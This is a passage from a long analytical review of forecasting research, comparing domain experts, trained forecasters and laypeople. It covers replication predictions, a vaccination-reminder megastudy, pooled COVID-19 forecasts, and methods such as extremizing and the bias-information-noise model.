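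In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020) asked 233 people without a psychology PhD to predict whether 27 findings from two of the same four projects would replicate. The participants included online workers, social media users and first-year psychology students. Those who read only a short description of each study were right 59% of the time. Those who were also told how strong the original evidence was, in a phrase such as "moderate evidence", were right 67% of the time.

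The researchers' 73% and the laypeople's 59% are not directly comparable. The 73% comes from markets that combined many people's views, while the 59% is the accuracy of laypeople's separate judgments. The markets also covered 103 findings, whereas the laypeople judged 27, and the traders could look up the original papers. Telling laypeople one fact about the evidence raised their accuracy by 8 percentage points, so some of the gap probably came from what people had read rather than from their training.

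The laypeople also had help from specialists. *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* (2022) notes that people outside a field have predicted replications better than chance when experts first wrote short, accessible descriptions of the studies. An organiser who replaced researchers with laypeople would still need researchers to write these descriptions. The descriptions may also contain much of what a specialist would have noticed, in which case the laypeople's lack of knowledge would matter less.

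### Experienced reviewers and beginners

Marcoci and colleagues compared people with more and less research experience. Participants judged claims from 100 preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed) about social and behavioural aspects of the COVID-19 pandemic. The 98 experienced participants were mostly graduate students and early-career researchers, and had published 8 papers on average. The 88 beginners were undergraduates. Participants in each group privately estimated the chance that a claim would replicate, saw and discussed their group's estimates, and then privately revised their own. Replication teams later completed 29 adequately large replications.

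The researchers scored each estimate as 1 minus its distance from the outcome, so giving a 70% chance to a claim that replicated scored 0.7. After discussion, experienced participants averaged 0.57 and beginners 0.58. The researchers' tests indicated that the true difference was at most 0.05 in either direction. Beginners' estimates were on the correct side of 50% for 69% of claims, compared with 61% for experienced participants.

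The groups' equal scores mean less because neither group did well. Nineteen of the 29 claims replicated, so someone who always predicted success would have been right 66% of the time. The correlation between predictions and outcomes was only 0.25 for experienced participants and 0.18 for beginners, neither statistically significant. The study gives little reason to think that experience helped with these claims, but experience may still help on questions that experienced people can answer.

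The scoring rule also hides any benefit from averaging. Probabilities on a yes-or-no question never fall on both sides of the outcome, so the average forecast's distance from it always equals the average of the individual distances. A simple average therefore cannot raise this score, however many people take part, whereas it would improve a Brier score. The rule is also not strictly proper. Someone who believed that a claim had a 65% chance would expect a score of 0.545 for reporting 65% and 0.65 for reporting 100%.

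The participants' experience was in judging research methods, not in the subjects of the preprints. Marcoci and colleagues doubt that anyone is an expert on topics as varied as COVID-19 humour in Italy and the lethality of the disease among older Mexicans. The study was therefore closer to comparing two groups of outsiders, one of which knew more statistics, than to comparing domain experts with outsiders.

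### When outsiders share a large error

The clearest case in which the choice of people mattered is *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2024). The study tested eight sets of text messages encouraging COVID-19 boosters on more than 3.6 million customers of CVS, an American pharmacy chain. One set also offered a free return trip to the pharmacy by Lyft, a taxi-style service. Among customers who received no message, 5.09% got a booster at CVS within 30 days.

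The researchers showed the messages to 199 laypeople and 163 behavioural scientists with PhDs, told them the vaccination rate without a message, and asked them to predict the rate with each message. The table shows the increases each group expected, in percentage points, based on its median forecasts.

| Message | Actual increase | Behavioural scientists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder with a free ride | 1.0 | 6.6 | 20.1 |
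| Reminder only (average of seven) | 1.1 | 3.4 | 12.2 |

The laypeople's estimates were 6 to 21 times too high, and the scientists' were 2 to 7 times too high. These figures combine the estimates of well over a hundred people in each group. Asking a thousand more laypeople would have made their estimate of 12.2 more precise but would not have moved it much closer to 1.1.

Milkman and colleagues think both groups failed to see that reminders can add only a little when few people are getting vaccinated anyway. The scientists may have done better because, unlike the laypeople, they knew the research. Several recent studies had found increases of up to 4 percentage points from similar messages, so expecting 3.4 was reasonable. DellaVigna and Pope gave their forecasters the results of three versions, including a high and a low score, which may be why outsiders' errors were proportionally so much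 smaller in that study.

Neither group could rank the messages by their effects. Both put the free-ride message first, but it did no better than the plainest reminder. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was −0.01 for laypeople and 0.24 for scientists. With only eight messages, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the difference does not show that the scientists were better. The task was also nearly impossible, because the best and worst messages differed by only 0.26 percentage points.

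Together with the button-pressing experiment, this suggests that researchers' knowledge helps more in predicting the size of an effect than in ranking several effects. Recchia and colleagues' pandemic survey fits this pattern. The experts' largest advantage was on fatality rates, where they may have known published estimates, and averaging a crowd's forecasts cannot supply a fact that almost nobody in the crowd knows.

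### What a pool of both groups would have scored

None of these comparisons includes a score for a pool of researchers and outsiders. In their main results, DellaVigna and Pope analyse their five groups separately, and Milkman and colleagues do the same with their two. Marcoci and colleagues compare experienced participants with beginners but do not combine them. The forecasters in Otis and the replication markets were all researchers, and those in Hoogeveen and colleagues were all laypeople. The published figures still put some limits on what a pool could have achieved.

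In the vaccination study, averaging the two groups' forecasts would have been less accurate than using the scientists' alone. Both groups' forecasts were too high for all eight messages, so the true effect never fell between them. For the free ride, the average of the two forecasts is an increase of 13.3 percentage points, which is about 12 points too high, while the scientists' forecast was less than 6 points too high. Giving the laypeople less weight would have reduced the error, but any weight above zero would have made the forecast less accurate than the scientists' own.

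In the button-pressing experiment, the academics' forecasts were 41 points too low on average, and the online workers' were about 139 points too low. Pooling the two groups' averages with equal weight would have given forecasts about 90 points too low on average. The pool's average error would have been at least that large, compared with 93 points for the academics alone, so at best it would have been about as accurate as the better group. Giving each person equal weight would have been worse, because the workers would have held 79% of the weight and the pool would have been about 118 points too low. For ranking, the workers alone scored 0.95, which left little room for the academics to help.

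Pooling academics with undergraduates was more likely to improve accuracy, because the two groups were almost equally accurate. The academics' average forecast had 1.29 times the squared error of the undergraduates', so weighting the two equally would have beaten the undergraduates alone if the correlation between their errors was below 0.75. The correlation could easily have been higher, because averaging within large groups makes the groups' errors more correlated. Calculating it requires the undergraduates' forecast for each version, which DellaVigna and Pope's main results do not include.

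For the COVID-19 preprints, the two groups' predictions correlated at 0.48 across all 100 claims, so the beginners were not simply repeating the experienced participants' views. If the correlation was the same on the 29 claims with results, and both groups' predictions varied by similar amounts, the average of the two would have had a correlation of about 0.25 with the outcomes, no higher than the experienced participants achieved alone. The beginners' different views would have cancelled some of the experienced group's mistakes, but their lower accuracy would have offset this gain.

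### Outsiders are not trained forecasters

Supporters of the other positions can object that almost nobody in these studies was a trained forecaster. The outsiders were students, online workers and social media users who weren't selected for past accuracy. Their poor predictions, as in the vaccination study, are therefore weak evidence against adding trained forecasters to a panel of specialists. A trained forecaster who looked up earlier trials of text reminders might have predicted an increase as small as the scientists did, or smaller. DellaVigna and Pope's selected workers show how much a selected group can differ from the crowd it came from.

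Good results for outsiders are open to the opposite objection, that many of these tasks need little specialist knowledge. Anyone who has done a dull job for money has some idea whether a bonus or a word of encouragement would make people press keys faster. People can also use everyday experience to judge whether a plainly explained psychological finding sounds plausible. But nobody can use it to predict the result of a vaccine trial or whether a new reactor design will work.

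DellaVigna and Pope accept that experts might have an advantage where economic or institutional details matter, as in health insurance, or where more previous research exists. Their forecasters also spent only minutes on the survey, while specialists who advise a government may spend weeks on a question and run a pilot study.

The evidence is therefore stronger that a crowd usually beats an individual than that the choice of crowd doesn't matter. Averaging made the forecasts of Otis's economists and of DellaVigna and Pope's academics much more accurate, but this only compares each crowd with its own members. When crowds were compared with each other, the undergraduates matched the academics, the selected workers beat them, and the unselected workers fell well behind on the size of effects. Researchers have to test specialists against trained forecasters to learn whether the choice between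 those two groups matters. In one large test, a 2022 tournament on existential risks, they were about equally accurate.

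## What happened when the groups were pooled: the COVID-19 studies

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several research teams put the same questions to specialists and outsiders and combined the answers. The most direct test of a mixed pool is the vaccine study from the summer of 2020, in which researchers scored a pool of 10 domain experts, a pool of 11 trained forecasters and a pool of both. Most of the other pandemic studies either combined people other than domain experts and trained forecasters or never compared the combination with each group alone.

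### Three pools of vaccine forecasts

Fifteen of the study's questions had answers by the time it appeared in a journal. In *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*, McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a regression to 234 log scores on these questions. Individual trained forecasters had the highest average score, followed by the linear pools and then by individual experts, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Whether a score came from an expert, a trained forecaster or a pool explained only 0.5% of the variation in scores, while the question being forecast explained about a further 42%.

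The regression treats the pools as one category and compares them with individuals. Trained forecasters appeared to predict better than the pools, but the regression does not compare the mixed pool with a pool of forecasters alone.

An earlier draft by McAndrew and colleagues makes that comparison for the six questions that had answers by June 2021. They ranked all the forecasts for each question on a scale where the best forecast scores 1.

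| Pool | Average rank | Middle half of its ranks | Questions on which it ranked in the top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.53 | 0.37 to 0.67 | 3 of 6 |
| Trained forecasters | 0.56 | 0.48 to 0.67 | 3 of 6 |
| Both | 0.58 | 0.53 to 0.60 | 5 of 6 |

The mixed pool had the best average rank, and its ranks varied the least. But its lead over the forecasters' pool was only 0.02, and six questions are far too few to tell such a small lead from luck. Ranks also don't measure how far ahead one forecast is of another. The forecasters' pool had the least variable log scores of the three. Across all 15 questions, McAndrew and colleagues found little difference in performance between the three pools.

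On the first six questions, each group's pool beat the other's three times. The experts' pool did better on both questions about approval dates and the one about when a treatment would be shown to save lives. The forecasters' pool did better on both questions about how well a vaccine would work and the one about how many vaccines would be in human trials by August. Supporters of a mixed pool would predict the reverse for approval dates and vaccine efficacy, because they would expect forecasters to know more about how long approvals take and virologists to know more about whether a vaccine works.

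### Results that arithmetic guarantees

In the vaccine study, the mixed pool was never the best or worst forecast on any question. McAndrew and colleagues take this as a sign that pooling can guard against inaccurate individuals. It can, but this result was guaranteed by the scoring method. The log score depends only on a curve's height at the true value, and a linear pool's height there is the average of its members' heights, which can't be above the highest or below the lowest.

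For the same reason, a linear pool of the two groups cannot beat both groups' own pools on a single question, just as an average cannot on a yes-or-no question. McAndrew and colleagues report that the mixed pool fell between the other two on every question but one. Averaging alone cannot produce that exception, so the three pools must have differed in some other way, perhaps in which forecasts each included.

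A mixed pool can still outscore both groups over several questions. Suppose the heights are 0.5 for the experts and 2 for the forecasters on one question, and the reverse on another. Each group's log score averages zero, while an equally weighted pool has a height of 1.25 on both questions and an average log score of 0.22. The pool does better because a drop in height lowers the log score more than an equal rise increases it.

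### What 15 questions can detect

Even if the mixed pool was better, the study probably had too few questions to show it. Suppose the two groups are equally accurate overall, but on each question one group, chosen at random, has a curve twice as high at the true value as the other's. An equally weighted pool would then have an expected lead over either group of about 0.06 in average log score. But its lead would vary from question to question with a standard deviation of about 0.35, so the average over 15 questions would have a standard error of 0.09, which is larger than the expected lead.

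Under these assumptions, researchers would need about 270 questions for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If one group's curve were four times as high as the other's, they would still need about 75.

The 15 questions were not independent either. Most were about the approval date or efficacy of what turned out to be the same vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech. Anyone who expected that vaccine to be late and only moderately effective would have done badly on most of the questions. The 234 scores don't solve this problem, because they come from 21 people and their pools.

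Participants saw the combined forecast partway through each survey, which may also have drawn their forecasts closer together and left less disagreement for the pool to average out. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that mixing is useless or that the two groups were equally good. In the draft, McAndrew and colleagues say they set out to give the public and health officials useful forecasts, not to evaluate forecasters rigorously.

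### A mistake both groups made

In June 2020, the mixed pool's median forecast for when a vaccine would show at least 70% efficacy was 13 August 2021. The Pfizer vaccine showed 95% efficacy, and the researchers recorded the answer as 10 December 2020, eight months earlier than the forecast. The pool had given a 12% chance of a vaccine reaching the threshold by that date.

The pooled forecasts were also too pessimistic on other questions. In August, the median forecast for the efficacy of a vaccine approved under emergency rules was 50%. In June, the pooled forecast was that researchers would show in March 2021 that some treatment reduced deaths from COVID-19. They did so in July 2020 with dexamethasone, an anti-inflammatory drug. The forecast had put the chance of success by then at only about 6%.

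McAndrew and colleagues say that both experts and trained forecasters underestimated how quickly the vaccines would be developed and how effective they would be. They suggest that participants had little data and relied on the history of vaccines that went through the standard approval process. This weakens the argument that the groups know different things, because past approval times are the kind of base rate that trained forecasters should add to a panel, and vaccine researchers already know them. When both groups rely on the same misleading record, averaging their forecasts does not remove the error.

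Later forecasts were more accurate. By September, the pool's median date for emergency approval in the United States was January 2021, about a month late. By then, participants had seen three more months of news about the trials and political pressure on the regulator. That news probably reduced the error more than adding more experts or trained forecasters in June would have.

### Metaculus against the disease modellers

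In spring 2020, Metaculus asked its own community some of the questions from McAndrew and Reich's weekly surveys of disease modellers, and published a comparison. This is only an approximate test of trained forecasters, because the community's members were not selected for their forecasting records.

On four questions, people assigned probabilities to several ranges of possible answers. The modellers' average Brier score was 0.66 and Metaculus's was 0.30, on the 0 to 2 scale. For example, the modellers gave a 24% chance to the range that contained the number of US cases reported by 10 May, and Metaculus gave it 63%. Most cases reported within a week of a forecast come from infections that have already happened, so better predictions of government policy can't explain much of Metaculus users' lead on questions like this one.

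Metaculus hosts forecasts, so it has an interest in publishing a result like this, and its tables are inconsistent. The modellers' score on one question is 0.67 in one table and 0.77 in another. The main average also leaves out a question about US cases on 26 April, on which Metaculus did badly, scoring 1.10 to the modellers' 0.73. The answer was to be taken from a spreadsheet at 4 p.m. that day, so some users forecast the figure for 26 April while others expected the sheet still to show the figure for 25 April. Leaving out an ambiguous question is reasonable, but here it helped Metaculus, which was reporting the result. Including the question would have raised Metaculus's average to about 0.46 and the modellers' to about 0.68, so Metaculus would still have led.

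Metaculus did not score a pool of the two groups, but the published figures allow a rough estimate of its score. On the 10 May question, an equal average of the two forecasts would have given the correct range a probability of 43.5%. The pool would have scored 0.37 at best, worse than the 0.22 Metaculus scored alone, and only if the two groups had put their remaining probability on completely different wrong answers. Under the same assumption, the pool would have averaged at least 0.37 across all four questions, compared with 0.30 for Metaculus. It would have done better than the modellers but worse than Metaculus.

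Metaculus published each group's median for four other questions, so the two can be averaged exactly. The table shows each forecast with its percentage error in brackets.

| Question (2020) | Outcome | Modellers | Metaculus | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths by 9 May | 72,527 | 69,945 (3.6%) | 63,700 (12.2%) | 66,823 (7.9%) |
| Illinois deaths by 9 May | 3,349 | 2,784 (16.9%) | 2,570 (23.3%) | 2,677 (20.1%) |
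| Louisiana deaths by 9 May | 2,267 | 2,814 (24.1%) | 2,200 (3.0%) | 2,507 (10.6%) |
| Georgia's daily cases, week of 9 May | 659 | 1,044 (58.4%) | 702 (6.5%) | 873 (32.5%) |
| Average error | | 25.7% | 11.2% | 17.7% |

The average of the two groups' forecasts would have been much less accurate than Metaculus alone, and its error would have been barely below 18.5%, the average of the two groups' errors. The two medians fell on opposite sides of the true value only in Louisiana, where the modellers' error was eight times as large as Metaculus's. An equal average of two such forecasts beats the better one only if the larger error is less than three times the smaller.

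Weighting the groups differently would not have helped. The modellers' root-mean-square percentage error was 2.4 times Metaculus's, and the correlation between the two groups' errors was 0.42. With that gap in accuracy, 0.42 is almost exactly the limit above which the best weighting gives the modellers no weight.

Yet most of this depends on one bad forecast of Georgia's cases, which turned a tie with Metaculus into a clear loss for the average of the two groups' forecasts. On the other three questions, which were about deaths, the modellers had an average error of 14.9%, while Metaculus and the average of the two groups' forecasts both had 12.8%. Measured by squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily, the average beats both groups on those three questions. Averaging may do well where the groups are similarly accurate, as they were on deaths, but four questions can't establish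 that.

### Pooling two crowds of generalists

In 2021, researchers combined forecasts from Metaculus with forecasts from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site run by the superforecasters' company. The results do not test whether mixing experts and forecasters improves predictions. Codi, Luk and colleagues (2022), in *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures*, collected 2,021 forecasts from 71 Metaculus users and 333 Good Judgment Open users between January and June 2021. The questions covered US cases, hospital admissions, deaths, vaccinations and new variants, one to three weeks ahead.

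The pool's median was closer to the truth than 62% of the individual forecasts, and for deaths it was closer than 75% of them. In one survey, its forecast of deaths was more accurate than all 59 individual forecasts. The pool's median was about as accurate as a combination of up to 48 computer models. Its average error was 33.5% on cases and 7% on deaths, compared with 32.8% and 10% for the combined models.

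This is good evidence that a large crowd can forecast an epidemic about as well as computer models can. We can learn little from it about mixing experts with trained forecasters, because both crowds were people who had signed up to a forecasting website. Codi and colleagues compared their pool with individuals and with computer models, but not with a pool of only Metaculus users or only Good Judgment Open users. Even if the combined crowd had beaten both, the gain would have come from combining two sets of generalists.

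The crowd also struggled to forecast how common the new variants would become, missing by 57% on average. Codi and colleagues suggest that participants had few useful signals for these questions, whereas rising cases gave them early warning of rising deaths. Virologists who track variants might have known more, but the study had no separate expert group, so it can't show how much they would have added.

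### Adding computer models to the crowd

In *Chimeric forecasting*, McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022) combined the two crowds' predictions from the same surveys with those of 46 computer models. They called the result a chimeric ensemble. It made six predictions of weekly US cases and six of weekly US deaths.

The researchers scored the forecasts with the weighted interval score, which many epidemic forecasters use for forecasts made up of ranges. It adds a penalty for wide ranges to a penalty for outcomes outside them, and lower is better. For cases, the best version of the chimeric ensemble had a lower average score than the computer models alone. For deaths, adding people's forecasts to the models made the forecast worse or left it about the same.

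The improvement on cases should be treated with some caution. People skipped 71% of forecasts, compared with 34% for the computer models. McAndrew and colleagues tried two strategies for dealing with the gaps, each with five methods of filling them in, and the benefit depended on which combination of strategy and method they used. An equal-weight combination using only forecasters who had missed nothing performed about as well as the models alone. With ten ways of filling the gaps and only six forecasts of cases to judge them on, at least one was likely to look good by luck. McAndrew and colleagues describe the study as a way of generating hypotheses.

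Bracketing, where two forecasts fall on opposite sides of the truth, doesn't explain the pattern either. For cases, the people's median and the models' median fell on the same side of the truth in all six surveys, so a simple average of the two could not have beaten the closer one. For deaths, where combining did not help, the medians fell on opposite sides once. Any gain on cases must have come from something else, such as better ranges or giving more weight to the people and models that had done well before.

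The results show what a crowd can add to computer models, but only indirectly what it can add to the people who built them. Epidemiologists built many of the models, so the chimeric ensemble is arguably a mixed pool of domain expertise and crowd forecasts. But a model contains only the part of its builder's knowledge that fits into equations and data. An epidemiologist who doubts a reporting figure or expects a school closure can say so in a survey, while the model's forecast will still be based on the data it was given.

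The study included some domain experts. McAndrew and colleagues invited 16 people with several years' experience of studying or modelling infectious disease to forecast on Metaculus. But participants were anonymous, and the researchers did not score the experts separately. Even if all 16 took part, they would have been only about 4% of the 391 people who forecast cases and deaths.

### Researchers and volunteers in Germany and Poland

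European researchers ran two similar projects in which participants said whether they were experts. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) covers 32 people who predicted weekly cases and deaths between October 2020 and March 2021. Seventeen called themselves experts, but a background in statistics, forecasting or epidemiology was enough to qualify. A skilled forecaster who had never studied disease could therefore count as an expert, so the label can't be used to separate domain experts from trained forecasters.

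Bosse and colleagues mainly compared the whole crowd with an ensemble of computer models. Two weeks ahead, the crowd's weighted interval score was 11% better than the ensemble's on cases and 26% worse on deaths. They suggest that people were good at spotting changes that are hard to model, but had trouble judging how a rise in cases would affect deaths.

The project also shows why an organiser can't choose whom to add to a pool by accuracy alone. On deaths, one of the team's own computer models scored 22% worse than the existing ensemble, nearly as bad as the crowd. Adding that model would still have improved the ensemble at every time horizon, while adding the crowd mostly made it worse. Because the model and the crowd were similarly accurate, the difference must lie in how their errors related to those already in the ensemble. This result is for an ensemble that took the median of its members'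 forecasts. When the researchers took the mean instead, the model's benefit mostly disappeared.

In a doctoral thesis that includes both projects, Bosse (2024) concludes that adding a forecast to the ensemble generally helped, even when that forecast was less accurate than the ensemble. This supports the diversity argument for combining models and people in general, but not specifically for combining experts with trained forecasters.

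### Experts and non-experts in the UK

The follow-up in the UK came closer to a real test, because the researchers compared the combined crowd's scores with those of each group's own aggregate. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2024), in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, ran a public contest for 13 weeks from May to August 2021, with a first prize of £100. Of the 90 participants, 21 said they worked in infectious disease modelling or had professional experience in a related field. The aggregates also include forecasts made through a second interface, which asked for the virus's reproduction number.

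The researchers took the median forecast of the experts, of the non-experts and of everyone together. They scored each median on both the raw numbers and their logarithms. Scoring the raw numbers gives most weight to weeks with many cases, especially the July peak. Scoring the logarithms gives more weight to proportional errors, so being wrong by half counts about the same in a quiet week as in a busy one.

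The table shows each group's weighted interval score relative to the combined crowd's. A figure above 1 means the group did worse than the combined crowd.

| | Experts, two weeks ahead | Non-experts, two weeks ahead | Experts, four weeks ahead | Non-experts, four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, raw numbers | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Cases, logarithms | 1.08 | 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
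| Deaths, raw numbers | 1.03 | 1.14 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| Deaths, logarithms | 1.29 | 1.06 | 1.17 | 1.18 |

The combined crowd beat the better group in seven of the eight comparisons. The experts did better than the combined crowd in the other, which was on the raw number of deaths four weeks ahead. Combining did not help as consistently in any of the other pandemic studies.

In the two-week forecasts of deaths, the experts did better than the non-experts when scored on raw numbers but much worse when scored on logarithms, so which group was better depended on the scoring method. The combined crowd beat both groups under either method. Pooling would therefore help a ministry that had to choose its forecasters before knowing which kind of error would matter most.

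But the combined crowd was also bigger, which would have produced some of its lead even if all its members had been experts. In a typical week, the experts submitted 8 forecasts of cases and the non-experts submitted 11, so the combined median drew on about 19. Averaging 19 experts' forecasts instead of 8 would reduce the typical error by about 7% if any two experts' errors had a correlation of 0.3, for example, and by about 2% if the correlation were 0.6. In forecasts made two weeks ahead, the combined crowd's lead over the better group was 3% to 8% of its own score. Size alone could therefore account for much of the lead, though this calculation is for means and the researchers used medians.

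There were also only 13 weekly forecasts, and they overlapped in time. Scores varied widely from week to week. When case forecasts were scored on raw numbers, the standard deviation of the scores was larger than their average. The eight comparisons are also not independent, since they involve the same people forecasting the same epidemic. Bosse found no strong difference between experts and non-experts and urges caution because of the small samples.

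Most participants submitted a forecast only once, and the study's authors supplied 22% of all the forecasts. The non-experts were volunteers who heard about the contest on Twitter or through the researchers' networks. Some may have been skilled forecasters, but they weren't selected for skill, so the study tested domain experts combined with interested members of the public. If volunteers like these can improve an expert panel, people with strong forecasting records might improve it more. But they might also follow the same data and models as the experts and so add less variety than the volunteers did.

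The UK team has published every individual forecast, so a researcher could separate the effect of mixing from the effect of group size. They could repeatedly draw panels of eight experts, panels of eight non-experts, and panels with four of each, then compare the scores. If the mixed panels still scored better, the advantage could not be due to having more members.

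## Whether the answer depends on how the forecasts are averaged

A mixed pool can forecast less accurately than the better of its two groups, either because the other group forecasts badly or because the organiser combined the forecasts badly. Those who would rely on a single group recommend dropping the other one, which is right if its forecasts are the problem. But if the problem is the formula for combining forecasts, supporters of a mixed pool can reply that the organiser should keep both groups and change the formula.

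### How much weight each group gets

The simplest formula gives each person equal weight. In the 2021 COVID-19 project that pooled 71 Metaculus users with 333 Good Judgment Open users, this would have given the Good Judgment Open users 82% of the weight. That share depends on how many people each website recruited, not on how well those people forecast.

Suppose that the 71 people were domain experts who mostly said 60%, and the 333 were trained forecasters who mostly said 20%. The mean of everyone's forecasts would be about 27%, while averaging the two groups' medians would give 40%. The median of all 404 forecasts would be even closer to 20% than the mean. If every expert gave a higher probability than every trained forecaster, the overall median would fall at about the 61st percentile of the trained forecasters' answers. It would stay close to 20% even if all the experts moved from 60%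 to 99%.

Giving each group equal weight is usually a better starting point, because adding people to a group doesn't remove the errors its members share. Suppose, as in the earlier comparison of panels, that everyone is equally accurate and that two people's errors have a correlation of 0.6 within a group and 0.4 between groups. Averaging the 333 forecasters leaves 60.1% of one person's error variance, and averaging the 71 experts leaves 60.6%, so the larger group has almost no advantage. Combining the two groups leaves 54% if each person has equal weight and 50% if each group does. Weighting each person equally therefore loses about 40% of the benefit of combining the groups.

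Equal group weights are riskier when one group is very small. With only three experts, each would get a sixth of the total weight, and one who typed 90% instead of 30% would raise the pooled forecast by 10 percentage points. Taking the experts' median first limits the effect of such an error. Equal weights also fail when one group is much less accurate than the other, as the two-group condition shows.

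### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

Changing the weights cannot fix every error in an average. Suppose the experts and the forecasters both start at 50% for an event, and both say 70% after studying it. Any weighted average of their forecasts is 70%, but whether that is right depends on whether the two groups used the same evidence.

If both groups forecast 70% after reading the same trial report, the second forecast adds no information, and the combined forecast should be 70%. But suppose the experts relied on laboratory results and the forecasters on past approval rates, and that each kind of evidence independently points the right way 70% of the time. Suppose also that 50 out of 100 such events happen. Both kinds of evidence point to "yes" for 0.7 × 0.7 × 50 = 24.5 of the events that happen and 0.3 × 0.3 × 50 = 4.5 of the 50 that don't. When both groups say 70%,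 the event happens in 24.5 cases out of 29, or about 84% of the time.

Each group is perfectly calibrated, but the average of their forecasts is underconfident. Ranjan and Gneiting proved a general version of this in 2010. According to McAndrew and colleagues' summary, a linear pool of calibrated probability distributions is necessarily too spread out, and so is not calibrated.

Underconfidence can determine whether a mixed pool predicts better than either group alone. Suppose the experts' evidence points the right way 80% of the time and the forecasters' evidence does so 65% of the time, independently. The correct way to combine their forecasts is to multiply the two groups' odds.

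| Forecast | Mean Brier score (0 to 1, lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Forecasters alone | 0.228 |
| Experts alone | 0.160 |
| Plain average of the two | 0.170 |
| Correct combination | 0.150 |

The forecasters had useful evidence, but taking a plain average wasted it. An organiser who tested only that average would wrongly conclude that the experts predicted better alone.

Forecasts of dates and quantities have the same problem. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives an example with three equally good forecasters, whose probability curves have an average variance of 3.5. Pooling them linearly adds the disagreement between their central estimates, which raises the average variance to 4.17. If the pool were calibrated, this variance would match the average squared error of its central estimate, but that error is 2.83.

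Organisers can instead average quantiles, which means averaging everyone's 5% points, then everyone's 50% points, and so on. In the same example this keeps the variance at 3.5, which is better but still too high. If a panel is split between spring and autumn, however, averaging quantiles creates the summer peak that a linear pool avoids.

### Extremizing

The usual correction is extremizing, which moves an averaged probability away from 50%. The Good Judgment Project's best algorithm in the comparison with intelligence analysts did this. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

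*t*(*p*) = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

where *p* is the average and *a* sets the strength of the correction. This is the same as raising the odds to the power *a*. When *a* is 1, nothing changes. When *a* is 2, 70% becomes 84%, which is the right answer for two groups with independent evidence. In the example with the more accurate experts, the same correction improves the plain average's score from 0.170 to 0.151, nearly matching the correct combination.

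Baron and colleagues give two reasons why averages need this correction. The first is that probabilities stop at 0 and 100%. If the best possible forecast is 99%, a careless person can be far too low but only slightly too high, so errors pull the mean towards the middle, though they do not pull the median in the same way. The second reason affects both the mean and the median. People who know they are missing information sensibly give less extreme forecasts, perhaps 60% when their own evidence suggests 90%. But the group as a whole has more information than any one member, so it can justify more confidence.

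The researchers tested the formula on 80 two-option questions from the first year of the IARPA tournament. On each question, they split the volunteers in half by self-rated expertise, then found the value of *a* that gave each half the best Brier score.

| Forecasts combined | Best *a* | Score before extremizing | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
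| Self-rated experts, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Everyone else, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Everyone else, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The self-rated experts needed less extremizing, presumably because they thought they were missing less information. They scored better than everyone else before extremizing but worse after it. So when researchers compare two groups' average forecasts, which group scores better can depend on whether they extremize the averages.

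These results somewhat overstate the benefit of extremizing, because the researchers chose *a* using the same questions that they scored. The margins they report for the two means' values of *a*, 0.05 and 0.09, show how much the estimates moved when they left out one question at a time. The usual conversion gives standard errors of about 0.4 and 0.8, so the difference between 2.43 and 3.08 could be due to chance. The volunteers were also self-rated experts, and may not have been domain experts.

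Satopää (2014) infers from results like these that forecasters seem to be interpreting different information rather than making random errors around one true probability. An average can never fall outside the range of the individual forecasts, yet aggregates often improve when they leave that range.

Extremizing makes the average forecast worse when the members share evidence or mistakes. If both groups forecast 70% because they read the same report, moving the average to 84% worsens its expected Brier score from 0.210 to 0.231. The harm is much greater when the average is on the wrong side of 50%. In the vaccine study, the average was 12% for an efficacy result that did arrive in time. Both groups had relied on the same history, so their agreement was not independent evidence, and extremizing with *a* at 2.5 would have lowered the forecast to 0.7%.

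Moving forecasts away from 50% is also wrong when the event was already unlikely. Suppose such events normally happen 5% of the time, and that experts and forecasters, using independent evidence, each raise the probability to 15%. Together, their evidence supports a forecast of about 37%, but the formula with *a* at 2 would lower the forecast to 3%. An organiser should extremize away from the base rate rather than from 50%, and so needs to ask the panel what the base rate was.

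Baron and colleagues later found cases in which the best *a* was below 1, probably because people's forecasts were already too extreme. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) is about the choice between extremizing and its opposite. A forum post, *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, objects that *a* gives analysts one more number to adjust. An organiser who chooses *a* after seeing the results can make almost any pool look better.

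### Bias, information and noise

The right correction depends on why people disagree. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that divides forecasting errors into three parts. Its example is a forecaster predicting whether two fair coins will both land heads. With no information about the tosses, the right forecast is 25%. If the forecaster learns the result of one toss, the forecast becomes 0 or 50%, and this variation comes from information. If the forecaster hears about an unrelated toss and mistakes it for one of the two, the forecast also becomes 0 or 50%, but the variation is noise. A forecaster who wrongly thinks each coin lands heads 60% of the time predicts 36% instead of 25%, which is bias.

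In the model, a real event happens if the total of all the relevant evidence, *Z*\*, is above zero. The forecaster has an impression of that total, *Z*. Bias is the average of *Z* minus the average of *Z*\*. Information is the covariance between *Z* and *Z*\*, which measures how much they move together. Noise is the rest of the variation in *Z*. The forecaster is unaware of the bias and noise, and so turns *Z* into a probability without correcting for them.

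The researchers fitted the model to tournament forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. The table shows how much each part contributed to improvements, as a percentage of the comparison group's Brier score.

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained individuals against untrained individuals | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
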